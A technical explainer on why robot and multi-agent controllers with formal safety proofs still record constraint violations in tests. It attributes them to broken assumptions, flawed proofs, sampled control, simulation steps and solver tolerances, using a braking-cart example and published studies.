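# Why systems with safety proofs still show violations in testing

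## What a safety proof promises and what a test measures

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system satisfies a stated constraint whenever a list of assumptions holds. Engineers write such proofs for robots, cars, neural networks and ordinary programs. For a pair of drones, the constraint might be that they never come closer than half a metre, and the assumptions might include that the equations of motion are exact or that the motors can deliver a certain force. In a test, an engineer runs the system, in simulation or on hardware, and counts violations, which are recorded events that break the constraint. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of units tested, which can be time steps, agents or whole episodes.

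Some papers report both a safety proof and a violation rate above zero, though a reader might expect a proved system to have a rate of exactly zero. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for groups of agents that have to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. At the upper level, a neural network trained by trial and error sets a nearby target for each agent every eight time steps. At the lower level, a fixed, unlearned formula turns the target into a control input and removes any part that would break a safety constraint. The theorem applies to the lower level and states that the whole group stays safe for all time if every agent starts out safe and the assumptions hold.

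Guo and colleagues then ran the controller in six simulated environments, four two-dimensional and two with drones in three dimensions. The share of agents that stayed safe for a whole run ranged from 98.58% in an environment where agents steer like bicycles to 99.87% in a detailed model of a small quadrotor. This means roughly one to fourteen of every thousand agents broke a constraint at some point.

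The violation rate depends heavily on whether it counts agents, agent-steps or episodes. An episode in the flat environments lasts 128 steps, so if each unsafe agent was unsafe for only one step, 1.42% of agents is equivalent to about 0.01% of agent-steps. With three agents per episode, as in training, up to 4.3% of episodes could contain a violation.

### The theorem's conditions and the simulation

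The theorem makes four assumptions about each agent individually. The first three are that the agent's possible states form a closed and bounded set that it cannot leave, that the constraint functions are smooth, and that at least one safe state exists. The fourth is that when an agent is at the limit of several constraints at once, its controls can act on each of them independently, which in matrix terms is a condition on rank. Guo and colleagues treat this rank condition as the important one. Under it, an agent with two controls can be at the limit of at most two constraints at once.

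Extending a safety proof from one agent to many adds conditions. Each control input must move only its own agent, both agents in a pair must use the same constraint, and every agent must observe its neighbours' positions and velocities. A suitable input within the agent's limits must always exist, and time must be continuous.

The proof relies on an extra number that the controller keeps for each constraint. This number can never be negative, and it should equal the margin the agent has left before the limit. As long as the two match, the margin cannot be negative either. Guo and colleagues choose the control formula so that any mismatch can only shrink, which means a mismatch that starts at zero stays at zero.

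In an appendix they give four explanations for the violations:

- The simulator moves in discrete steps. Each step can open up a mismatch roughly in proportion to its length.
- Each agent applies constraints only to the three nearest agents or obstacles. With three agents and three obstacles on a flat map, every agent has five others around it, and the two it leaves out get no guarantee. The nearest three also change as the agents move, and a newly added constraint need not start with a mismatch of zero.
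- Three constraints can reach their limits together while a flat agent has two controls. The matrix then loses rank, and the formula yields a least-squares compromise where the proof needs an exact cancellation.
- Each agent estimates its neighbours' states from what it can observe, and the estimation error enters the formula.

All four causes are plausible, and each corresponds to a condition of the theorem that the simulation did not meet. But Guo and colleagues did not measure how many violations came from each, and their main text omits the loss of rank. The published figures therefore don't show whether halving the time step would remove most of the violations or hardly any.

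### Safe sets, barrier functions and filters

Much of the work on provably safe control shares a vocabulary, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out in its standard form. Take a system whose state x (its positions, speeds and so on) changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the control input, f describes how the system moves when left alone, and g describes what the input adds. A function h gives every state a number, zero or above for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. (Guo and colleagues use the opposite sign.) The safe set is then

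C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

In a theorem of this kind, "safe" means that the set C is forward invariant, that is, a system that starts in C never leaves it.

The mathematician Nagumo found the basic test for invariance in the 1940s. Provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary of C, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point. That condition says nothing about the interior, so it gives a controller no guidance until the system has already reached the edge. A control barrier function extends the condition inwards. Inside the safe set h may fall, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it nears zero. In symbols, h is a control barrier function if at every state some allowed input u achieves

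ḣ = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

with α a positive constant. Ames and colleagues allow a more general increasing function of h on the right; the constant multiple is a simple choice that recent work still uses, for example *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026). If the inequality holds at every moment, h can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never drops below zero.

The condition is linear in u, and that makes it cheap to enforce. Suppose some other controller, perhaps a neural network with no guarantee at all, proposes an input u_nom. A safety filter replaces it with the closest input that meets the condition:

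u* = the u that minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and the filter solves a new one at every step. The filter leaves a proposal unchanged if it already meets the condition. Guo and colleagues avoid the QP for speed. Training with their formula was about fourteen times faster than training with a QP-based controller on the same hardware.

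The main theorem in Ames and colleagues is that C is forward invariant if h is a control barrier function, the gradient of h vanishes nowhere on the boundary, and the controller always applies an input that meets the condition. The controller must also be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out sudden jumps in the input as the state changes. An earlier statement of the theorem omitted the gradient condition, although the proof depended on it, and Ames and colleagues later added it. They caution that noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of C.

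### What follows from a violation

Theorems like these have the form "if assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold, no violation occurs", so a violation rate above zero does not by itself contradict them. If a violation is real, and not a sensor or logging error, then an assumption failed, the proof is wrong, or the test checked a different property from the one proved.

Failed assumptions are easy to overlook because authors may never have checked them. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in robotics papers. Researchers take a function h from the geometry of the scene, such as the distance to an obstacle, call it a control barrier function and quote the theorem. The hard part is showing that, at every state in the safe set, some allowed input meets the theorem's condition. Without that step, the result amounts to "the system is safe if some controller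 keeps it safe". Kim's example is a robot that touches a wall while moving into it at the speed of light, with its acceleration limited to 1. Assuming that a safe controller exists would give a safety theorem even for this robot, which cannot stop in time.

Kim also simulated a robot crossing a crowd of 20 moving obstacles. With a QP filter, the robot collided in 9.8% or 10.8% of 500 episodes, depending on how Kim had trained the policy behind the filter. Without the filter, it collided in 15.6% and 19.4%. The filter reduced collisions, but Kim points to two conditions for a guarantee that may have failed. A robot with limited speed may be unable to satisfy several constraints at once, and the filter ran only every tenth of a second.

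Assumptions can also enter through the model of the physics, where they are harder to spot. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. (KeYmaera is a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.) The paper's first model lets the car move only while its speed is at or below the set speed. This makes the safety property provable even for a controller that always accelerates, because the model contains no motion above the set speed. A real car with that controller would exceed the set speed within seconds.

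Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended the barrier condition to systems with random noise and stated a theorem that any such system meeting the condition stays safe forever with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem using Brownian motion, the random motion of a particle with no drift or control. Let the safe positions be x ≥ 0 and set h(x) = x. The barrier condition reduces to 0 ≥ −h, which is true at every safe position. By the theorem, a particle that starts at zero should never go negative, but at any given later time it has an even chance of being negative.

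The mistake was in an induction that moved from one time interval to the next and assumed that the intervals together cover all of time. For Brownian motion, every interval after the first shrinks to a single instant, so that assumption fails. Clark wrote the original paper, and So and colleagues list five later works that used its guarantee. A system built on that theorem could leave its safe set even when every listed assumption held.

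Some tests measure something the theorem does not cover. This is partly the case in Guo and colleagues, where the controller enforces constraints against the nearest three neighbours, but a collision with a fourth still makes the agent unsafe. The strength of the guarantee also matters. An absolute guarantee excludes every violation as long as the assumptions hold. A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of a violation, for instance by keeping the system safe through a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. A guarantee on average limits the expected total of some cost, such as the number of unsafe steps per episode.

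Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the last two are not equivalent. An average of one unsafe step per episode could mean one in every episode, or a hundred in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. Two surveys, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also include a category for soft constraints, which only encourage safe behaviour. A single violation is evidence of a broken assumption, a wrong proof or a mismatched test only if the guarantee was absolute.

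### A cart that must stop before a wall

Consider a cart on a straight track, at distance d from a wall and moving towards it at speed v. Its designer assumes that the brakes can slow it by b = 2 m/s². Braking fully from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the cart covers v²/(2b) metres before it stops. Define

h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would be left over if the cart braked fully from now on. At 4 m/s it needs 4 metres to stop, so at 10 metres from the wall h is 6. The safety filter lets the driver do anything while h is positive and applies full braking once h ≤ 0, until the cart stands still. It then holds the cart there.

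To see that this works in continuous time, let a be the cart's acceleration towards the wall. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and v changes at rate a, which gives

ḣ = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b).

Under full braking a = −b, the bracket is zero, so h stops changing. While the driver is in control h may fall, but it changes continuously, so it must reach zero before it can become negative. The brakes then come on and hold it at zero. Because d equals h plus v²/(2b), and neither term is ever negative, d is never negative. If the cart in the example coasts at 4 m/s, it travels 6 metres in 1.5 seconds. At that point h reaches zero with the cart 4 metres from the wall, and the cart brakes to a stop at the wall two seconds later.

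It comes to rest exactly at d = 0, just touching the wall. The proved property, d ≥ 0, allows this. A test that counts any contact as a collision would record a violation even though the proof is correct and all its assumptions hold.

A QP filter would brake the same cart more gradually. Rearranging the barrier condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration, a ≤ b(αh/v − 1), which falls smoothly to full braking as h goes to zero. With α = 1 per second, a cart at 4 m/s with h = 2 would have to brake at 1 m/s² or harder. The simple filter jumps from the driver's command to full braking, so it fails the continuity requirement in the theorem of Ames and colleagues, and proving it safe requires the direct argument above.

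Quesel and colleagues prove nearly the same thing by machine, for a car that must stop at a stop sign. The car, at position p with speed v and braking deceleration B, may accelerate only while p + v²/(2B) < S, where S is the position of the sign. The formula they give to KeYmaera is conditional: if the initial conditions hold, then every run, through any number of rounds of control and motion, satisfies p ≤ S. They add that this version would be difficult or impossible to build, because it needs a sensor that continuously measures position and speed.

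The cart's proof depends on at least these assumptions:

- The cart starts with h ≥ 0.
- The brakes deliver 2 m/s² whenever the filter calls for it.
- The filter acts at the very instant h reaches zero.
- The filter knows d and v exactly.
- The wall stays where it is, and the cart obeys the two equations of motion.
- The program computes h without rounding and contains no bugs.

Breaking one of them can leave the cart without enough distance to stop. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier condition also drives a system back into its safe set after a disturbance, but that requires spare force, and a cart at full braking has none. Full braking only holds h at its current value, so if the brakes come on at h = −0.1 m, the cart needs ten centimetres more track than it has.

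## Controllers that update only at intervals

The cart's proof assumes that the filter acts at the very instant h reaches zero. A digital controller cannot do that. It reads its sensors, computes an input, sends it to the motors and leaves it unchanged until the next update, perhaps a hundredth or a tenth of a second later. Keeping the input constant between two updates is called a zero-order hold. For an update interval T, with updates at the times t_k = kT,

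u(t) = u_k whenever t_k ≤ t < t_k + T.

The barrier condition ḣ ≥ −αh applies to a single state and input. If the controller checks it at time t_k, the input u_k satisfies it for the state at that time. The controller then holds u_k until the next update while the state changes, so the condition may fail in between. The controller therefore enforces the condition only at update times, while the invariance theorem requires it to hold at all times.

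Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s and is just over 1 m from the wall when the filter runs. It needs exactly 1 m to stop, so h is slightly above zero and the filter leaves the driver in control. The next update comes 0.1 s later. If the driver coasts, the cart covers 0.2 m in that time and starts braking with 0.8 m left. It would need another 0.2 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. If the driver accelerates at 2 m/s², the cart covers 0.21 m and reaches 2.2 m/s. It then needs 1.21 m to stop, which would take it 0.42 m past the wall.

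Practically every approach in which the driver coasts ends past the wall. At a steady 2 m/s, h falls by 0.2 m per interval, so its value at the last update before it reaches zero can be anywhere between 0 and 0.2 m. The overshoot is 0.2 m minus that value. Updating ten times as often would limit the overshoot to 2 cm, but practically every such approach would still end past the wall, so a violation rate that counts runs would hardly change.

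Many engineers accept such small overshoots. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, note that robot controllers often update more than 1,000 times a second and that engineers generally treat such systems as continuous. At that rate the coasting cart overshoots by 2 mm at most. The proof no longer covers this overshoot, and whether it counts as a violation depends on the test's threshold.

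### A margin for the time between updates

A controller can keep the original guarantee by demanding more at each update. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive how much more. (They write the safe set as h ≤ 0, so the signs here are reversed.) Let η ≥ 0 be a bound on how fast ḣ can fall, valid for every state the system could reach within one interval and for every allowed input. At each update, the controller must choose an input u that satisfies

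ḣ(x_k, u) ≥ −(γ/T)h(x_k) + ½Tη

where x_k is the current state and γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1.

To see why this is enough, look at the system τ seconds into the hold. By then ḣ has fallen by at most ητ. Adding up its values from the start of the hold gives

h(t_k + τ) ≥ h(x_k) + τḣ(x_k, u) − ½ητ².

Inserting the condition for ḣ(x_k, u) and collecting terms gives

h(t_k + τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h(x_k) + ½ητ(T − τ).

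If h(x_k) is nonnegative, both terms on the right are nonnegative for every τ between 0 and T. So the system stays safe throughout the hold and is still safe at the next update, where the same argument applies again.

The term −(γ/T)h limits how much of the remaining distance to the boundary one hold may use up. With γ = 1, h may fall at a rate that would bring it to zero just as the hold ends if the rate stayed constant. A smaller γ makes the approach more gradual. The term ½Tη accounts for changes in the rate during the hold. By the end of the hold, ḣ may be lower than at the start by up to Tη, and its average over the hold is lower by at most half of that.

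For the cart, let the driver's acceleration be limited to 2 m/s², like the brakes. While the acceleration a stays constant, ḣ = −v(1 + a/b) falls at the rate a(1 + a/b), which is greatest under full acceleration, so η = 4 m/s². With T = 0.1 s and γ = 1 the condition becomes

v(1 + a/b) ≤ 10h − 0.2.

At 2 m/s, the driver may accelerate fully only if h is at least 0.42 m, which is exactly what one hold of full acceleration uses. Coasting requires 0.22 m, although one hold of coasting uses only 0.20 m. The requirement is 2 cm larger because the controller must set η before it chooses an input, so η must allow for the worst possible input.

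In the last 2 cm before the boundary, where h is below 0.02 m, no input satisfies the condition, because full braking only keeps h constant and the condition requires h to grow. Full braking is still the right action there, but the designer has to add it as a separate rule. Breeden and colleagues prove that a valid input always exists if two requirements are met. The first is that every safe state has an input that achieves ḣ ≥ −Γh + m, for fixed positive numbers Γ and m. The second is that T is no longer than either γ/Γ or 2m/M, where M bounds how fast ḣ can fall anywhere in the safe set. The cart fails the first requirement because the largest ḣ it can achieve at h = 0 is 0, so m would have to be zero and no update interval would be short enough.

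Singletary and colleagues had the same difficulty with a different repair, which checks the barrier condition for every state the system could reach during the hold. Near the edge of the safe set, that check can fail for every input even though the system is still safe. They use a backup controller that takes over in such states.

Earlier margins were far larger. Each is the greatest distance the state can move during a hold, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which here is the most that the terms of the barrier condition can change per unit of distance. In the oldest version that Breeden and colleagues examine, the bound on that distance grows exponentially with T. They first replace it with a bound proportional to T, and then derive the condition with η. Both Lipschitz margins ensure that the barrier condition itself holds throughout the hold, which is more than safety requires. The condition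 with η ensures only that h stays at or above zero, and its margin is never more than half of the Lipschitz margin that uses the proportional bound.

Breeden and colleagues simulated a unicycle, a robot that can drive forward and turn, going around an obstacle of radius 10 with a controller that updated every 0.1 s. The margin added to the right side of the barrier condition was about 10⁵⁰ for the exponential form, 570 for the proportional form and 0.13 for the form based on η. A robot with a top speed of 5 cannot meet the condition with either of the first two margins, and controllers that used them steered away from the target.

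Any margin also makes part of the safe set off limits. Breeden and colleagues measure this cost as the largest value of h at which the condition may already stop the system from moving closer to the boundary. For the unicycle, the smallest values that each method can achieve are:

| Update interval | Exponential Lipschitz margin | Proportional Lipschitz margin | Margin based on η |
|---|---|---|---|
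| 0.1 s | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 s | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 s | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The excluded strip in the last column is T²M/(2γ) deep, so updating ten times as often makes it a hundred times thinner, while the proportional margin improves only tenfold. In another simulation, the unicycle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 wide. It got through with the margin based on η, but stopped in front of the corridor with the best of the other methods.

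*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) uses the same margin, but its proof has some gaps. Its filter holds each input for 0.05 s. In simulation, the filter steered a car model past a round obstacle from 500 starting points and a planar flying robot from 443. The QP always had a solution and no run was unsafe, even though one version of the filter let the car pass the obstacle at a median distance of about 1 mm. But η came from a numerical search that could miss the worst case, and there is no proof that the QP will always have a solution. According to the paper, such a proof is hard to get because the controller would need spare force at the boundary, and reserving that force shrinks the set of states for which safety is provable.

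A system without a margin can also pass its tests. The barrier condition is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so breaking it between updates does not always cause a violation. *Safe Unicycle Navigation Among Multiple Obstacles Under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) compares a continuous-time constraint, re-solved every 0.02 s, with one that includes a margin for holding the control input for 0.1 s. Both kept the robot safe, but only the second guarantees safety between updates. The second was also more conservative, by the largest proportion close to the obstacle, where the robot has the least room.

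### Staying close to the safe set

Designers who leave out the margin can often prove a weaker result, namely that the system stays in a slightly larger set. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, turn the common belief that fast sampling makes violations small into a theorem. During a hold, the controller is acting on an outdated state. If the state changes at a speed of at most B, it is out of date by at most BT. If the controller is Lipschitz with constant L, its input is then off by at most LBT. And if a unit of input changes ḣ by at most λ, then

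ḣ ≥ −αh − λLBT.

Outside the safe set, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the condition pushes the system back. At h = −d, where d = λLBT/α, this push is as strong as the error, and the system cannot go further out. The set of states with h ≥ −d is therefore forward invariant, provided that the bounds hold throughout this larger set. A short enough update interval makes d as small as required. *Power System CBFs* (2026) contains a similar result for controllers of electrical grids, in which the enlargement of the safe set is also proportional to the update interval.

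This matches a common pattern in tests, in which violations occur but are shallow and become shallower as the controller updates more often. It also means that such a proof does not predict a violation rate of zero for the original constraint. However, the theorem does not cover the cart, because the simple filter's abrupt switch has no Lipschitz constant and a QP filter would require more than full braking once h is negative. The cart's overshoot is still limited, but only because the cart can travel only a limited distance during one hold.

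Bahati and colleagues also show how to keep the original safe set. They add a term of adjustable strength to the input that pushes h upwards, and prove that the system never leaves the set if updates are frequent enough. In their simulation of one car following another, slow updates still led to violations but fast ones did not. Their formula for the longest safe interval is very conservative and contains several constants that they describe as difficult to find in practice. As an alternative, they let the controller update whenever the barrier condition is about to fail, which requires a sensor that measures the state continuously, as in the stop-sign model of Quesel and colleagues.

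### States in which the filter switches off

The added push works only if the input can influence h at the boundary. The input appears in the barrier condition through the term ∇h(x)·g(x)u, so where ∇h(x)·g(x) is zero, the condition holds either for every input or for none. If it holds, the filter's QP returns the other controller's proposed input unchanged.

This happens to the cart when it stands still. In ḣ = −v(1 + a/b), the acceleration a is multiplied by −v/b, which is zero at v = 0. Suppose the cart has stopped exactly at the wall and the driver asks for full acceleration. The barrier condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, so a QP filter lets the request through. In continuous time this is harmless, because the condition requires braking as soon as the cart has any speed. With a hold of 0.1 s, the cart moves 1 cm into the wall and reaches 0.2 m/s, and it needs another centimetre to stop.

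Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, demonstrated the problem on a small quadrotor. They first simulated a model with two state variables, using an ellipse as the safe set and an update interval of 1 ms. The proposed input, a constant −0.1, took the system out of the safe set both with and without the filter. With the filter, the state drifted into the region where the input has almost no first-order effect on h, and the filter's output then jumped back and forth between −3.20 and 2.04, a behavior known as chattering. The filter lets an unsafe input through for one interval, the state moves to where the input has a larger effect on h again, the filter overcorrects, and the cycle repeats.

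The real quadrotor, which weighed 33 grams, was supposed to avoid hitting the floor while descending. The filter updated every 0.167 s, and again the quadrotor left the safe set both with and without it. Brunke and colleagues tried three repairs:

- The QP gets an extra cost that pulls the input towards a known safe controller as the effect of the input on h shrinks. The quadrotor stayed in the safe set, with much weaker chattering.
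- The designer rotates the safe set, so that the filter is inactive only in states where the proposed input is harmless. The quadrotor stayed inside and did not chatter.
- Several straight-edged constraints replace the ellipse, each chosen so that the input always affects it. The quadrotor briefly left the new, smaller set but not the original one.

States where the input has no first-order effect on h are common. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) builds on an earlier result to show that they must exist whenever the safe set is closed and bounded, h is smooth with a nonzero gradient on the boundary, and the input acts in the same direction everywhere. For a system with one input, this is because a line parallel to the direction in which the input pushes the state can slide towards the set until it just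 touches. At that point the input moves the state along the boundary, so h does not change to first order.

In this follow-up, a simulated system with a single ellipse chattered and broke its constraint even at 10,000 updates a second. Two overlapping ellipses, chosen so that the input always affects at least one of them, prevented both problems. Brunke and colleagues derived an upper limit on the update interval for the two-ellipse version. Their proof requires shrinking the safe set, by less than 0.001 in h at 10,000 updates a second. At 100 updates a second, the shrinkage was so large that the QP had no solution, and the guarantee was lost. When they left out the shrinkage, the simulated system still behaved much as before. A real quadrotor with 60 updates a second violated its constraint with one ellipse but not with two.

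### Switching to the safe controller one interval early

If a filter switches abruptly between two controllers, as the cart's first filter does, a natural fix is to switch earlier. The cart's designer can calculate how much h could fall in one hold under the worst driver, 0.42 m at 2 m/s, and brake whenever h is at or below that. This makes the cart safe again, because the driver cannot reduce h to zero in one hold, and h stays constant once the brakes are on.

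Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, applies the same idea to systems too complicated for a formula. The method starts from a backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which a collision is unavoidable even with the best possible control. A solver computes this set numerically on a grid of states. For the cart, the tube would be the states with h below zero. The standard filter lets the other controller run until the system reaches the tube's boundary, then switches to the control that best avoids a collision. Borquez's version also computes a larger tube, the set of all states from which the worst possible input could drive the system into the first tube within one update interval, and switches at the larger tube's boundary.

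The test used a simulated car that drives at a constant 0.3 m/s and can only steer. It had to cross a 2 by 5.6 m enclosure with four round obstacles while random disturbances of up to 0.03 m/s pushed it off course. The controller behind the filter was designed to ignore the obstacles. The filter had an exact model of the car and its exact state, which rules out two other common causes of violations. Borquez ran each filter 100 times at each of four update intervals. Penetration is the median depth the car reached inside the forbidden area in unsafe runs.

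| Update interval | Safe runs, standard filter | Safe runs, expanded filter | Penetration, standard filter | Penetration, expanded filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

(The text of the paper gives the range for the expanded filter as 67 to 89, but the highest figure in its table is 86.)

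The standard filter shows the same pattern as the coasting cart. Quadrupling the interval made the violations roughly three times as deep, but nearly all runs were unsafe at every setting. The expanded filter prevented most violations, but 14% to 33% of runs were still unsafe.

That is surprising, because the paper's Proposition 1 states that the expanded filter guarantees safety under sampled control for any start outside the larger tube. The proof covers three cases for the car's position at the next update. If the car is still outside the larger tube, it is safe. It cannot be in the original tube, because the larger tube is built so that no input could take the car there in one interval. If it is in the strip between the two boundaries, the filter switches to the safe controller, and the proof relies on an earlier result that this controller can keep the car out of the original tube from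 then on.

But that result comes from the continuous-time theory, in which the safe controller can change its steering at every instant. In the simulation, its steering command also stays fixed for a whole interval. In 0.4 s the car travels 12 cm and can turn by 17 degrees, so a command that was right at the start of the interval may be wrong before the end. The cart avoids this problem only because full braking is the right action for as long as it is moving. Borquez later acknowledges that the method "does not provide guarantees" and gives the reliance on continuous control as the reason. The proof of the proposition therefore has a gap, and the unsafe runs do not contradict a valid theorem.

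This gap may not explain all of the remaining violations. The expanded filter did better with longer intervals, but it should have done worse if holding the safe controller's command were the main problem. Borquez suggests that a longer interval produces a larger expansion, and that this extra room absorbs other errors because the actual controller is less aggressive than the worst case.

One such error might come from the grid. The solver computed both tubes on a grid with a spacing of 2 cm, and the median penetrations with the expanded filter, 5.7 to 16.3 mm, are all smaller than that. At an update interval of 0.1 s, the car can move only about 3.3 cm, so the whole expansion is less than two grid cells wide. At 0.4 s it can move about 13 cm. An error of a fraction of a cell in the tube's boundary would matter most at the shortest interval, where the filter did worst. This is an inference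 from the published figures, not a finding of Borquez. Solvers of this type can be accurate to well below the grid spacing, and only a repeat with a finer grid would show whether the grid is responsible.

### Update, integration and checking intervals

A simulated test involves three intervals that are easy to confuse. The controller's update interval is how long it holds each input. The simulator's integration step is the amount of simulated time it advances the equations of motion in one calculation. The checking interval is the time between checks of whether the constraint holds. A test on a real robot has no integration step but still has a checking interval.

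The integration step can produce violations that no physical system would have. The simplest integration rule, Euler's method, assumes that the speed stays constant during each step. Suppose the cart is moving at 4 m/s and starts braking fully exactly 4 m from the wall, so that in reality it stops at the wall. With an Euler step of 0.1 s, the simulated cart travels 4.2 m, because each step uses the speed from before that step's braking, and the test records a collision 20 cm deep. If the program instead updates the speed first and uses the new speed to move the cart, the simulated cart stops after 3.8 m, and the test could miss a real overshoot of up to 20 cm.

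A robot's heading is often stored as a cosine c and a sine s, which satisfy c² + s² = 1. One Euler step of length T at turning rate ω changes the sum to 1 + ω²T², which no heading can produce. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis* therefore uses the exact continuous equations in its proof and deals with the hold separately. Its simulation also separates the integration step from the hold, taking 0.01 s steps within each 0.05 s hold and using a more accurate integration rule than Euler's.

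The controller in *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) simulates many random trajectories, applies a QP filter to each and combines the best ones into a plan. It then uses the same filter to correct the plan's first input before the robot carries it out. Coker and Cui prove that the filtered system never leaves its safe set, provided that the QP has a solution and its outputs stay bounded. They note that the proof is for continuous time and does not carry over directly to Euler steps. With a large enough step, a simulated trajectory can leave the safe set although the true one would not. In their experiments, a finer step reduced these errors, and at 2 ms none of the executed trajectories left the set.

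Coker and Cui attribute the improvement to more accurate integration. But their filter runs at every integration step, so a smaller step also shortens the time each control input is held. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. Coker and Cui leave a guarantee for sampled control to future work. Guo and colleagues list discrete time steps among the causes of their violations, and the same ambiguity may apply there.

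How often a test checks for violations affects how many it counts, but not how the system moves. If a cart stops past the wall, a single check at the end will find the violation. A robot that clips an obstacle and drives on is easier to miss. In Borquez's test, an obstacle plus the allowance for the car's body is a circle with a radius of 27 cm. A car that drives straight and cuts 5.7 mm into this circle is inside it for 11 cm, or 0.37 s. A test that checked only at the controller's updates, 0.4 s apart, could miss this violation because the car could be outside the circle at both the update before and the update after.

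A designer can replace the barrier condition with a discrete-time version, such as h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k), which compares the value of h at one update with its value at the next. As Bahati and colleagues point out, such designs guarantee safety only at the updates. A test that checks only at the updates will report no violations even when the system leaves the safe set in between. A test that checks more often can record a higher violation rate for the same motion. If a single variable in the simulation code sets the controller's update interval, the physics time step and the interval between checks, changing it alters the controller, the simulated physics and the violation count at the same time.

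## Solvers that stop before an exact answer

Even at the moment of an update, the filter's input may slightly violate the barrier condition. The proof assumes that the filter applies the exact solution of its QP, but most general-purpose QP solvers improve a guess step by step and stop once the remaining error falls below a preset tolerance. The returned input can then break the constraint by roughly that tolerance, and the solver still labels the problem "solved".

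OSQP, an open-source solver, shows how this works. According to OSQP's *The solver*, it handles constraints of the form l ≤ Au ≤ m, where u is the input and l and m are lower and upper limits. At each iteration it compares the constraint values Au with a second set of values, z, that lies exactly within the limits. It stops when no entry of Au differs from its partner in z by more than

ε = ε_abs + ε_rel × (the largest entry of Au or z, ignoring signs)

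and a similar test on the cost is also met. No constraint can then be broken by more than ε. The default settings, from OSQP's *Solver settings*, Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* and the documentation of Clarabel, differ by up to five orders of magnitude:

| Solver | Default constraint tolerance | Looser tolerance for a "reduced accuracy" answer |
|---|---|---|
| OSQP | 10⁻³, plus 10⁻³ times the largest constraint value | ten times the set tolerance |
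| Gurobi | 10⁻⁶ | none listed |
| Clarabel | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |

The software that calls a solver may change these values. *Dealing with Solver-Specific Parameters*, a guide to the R optimization package CVXR, lists 10⁻⁵ for both of OSQP's tolerances. An engineer therefore can't tell from the solver's name alone which tolerance was used.

### From a tolerance to a distance

Suppose the solver's error is never more than ε, so that the filter enforces only

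ḣ ≥ −αh − ε.

This has the same form as the inequality for slow updates in the theorem of Bahati and colleagues, with ε as the error. At h = −ε/α the push back towards the safe set equals the error, so a system that starts in the safe set never falls below that value. If the error is always ε in the unsafe direction and the driver always asks for more speed than the filter allows, h approaches −ε/α.

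With α = 1 per second and ε = 0.001 m/s, the cart can go at most 1 mm past the wall. Lowering α to 0.1 per second raises that limit to 1 cm, because the filter's correction for a negative h is then ten times weaker. Control theorists call this kind of guarantee input-to-state safety when ε comes from an outside disturbance. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) illustrates it with a simulated inverted pendulum, which leaves its safe set under disturbances if the filter doesn't account for them.

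When h is negative, the exact QP requires more than full braking, but the solver still accepts full braking down to h = −1 mm because the shortfall is at most ε.

When this happens, a test that counts every h below zero records a violation, but a test with a threshold of 1 cm does not. If every run ends with the cart pressed against the limit, the violation rate is 100% under the first test and 0% under the second. As with faster updates, a smaller ε makes the violations shallower but not necessarily less frequent.

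Whether a test shows a violation also depends on how long it runs. Starting from h = 2 m, with the error at its worst throughout, the cart takes ln(2001) ≈ 7.6 seconds to reach h = 0, so a five-second test shows no violation. With ε = 10⁻⁶ m/s, it takes about 14.5 seconds.

A millimetre is small compared with the 20 cm that the coasting cart could lose during a 0.1 s hold. With well-chosen units, solver tolerance mostly matters in tests with a threshold at or near zero, but it can matter much more if the units are poorly chosen.

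### Units and badly scaled barriers

Gurobi's tolerance is absolute, so it applies to the numbers in a constraint regardless of their units. If a solver's absolute tolerance is 0.001 and positions are in metres, the cart can end up 1 mm past the wall. The same tolerance allows 1 m if positions are in kilometres, and 0.001 mm if they are in millimetres.

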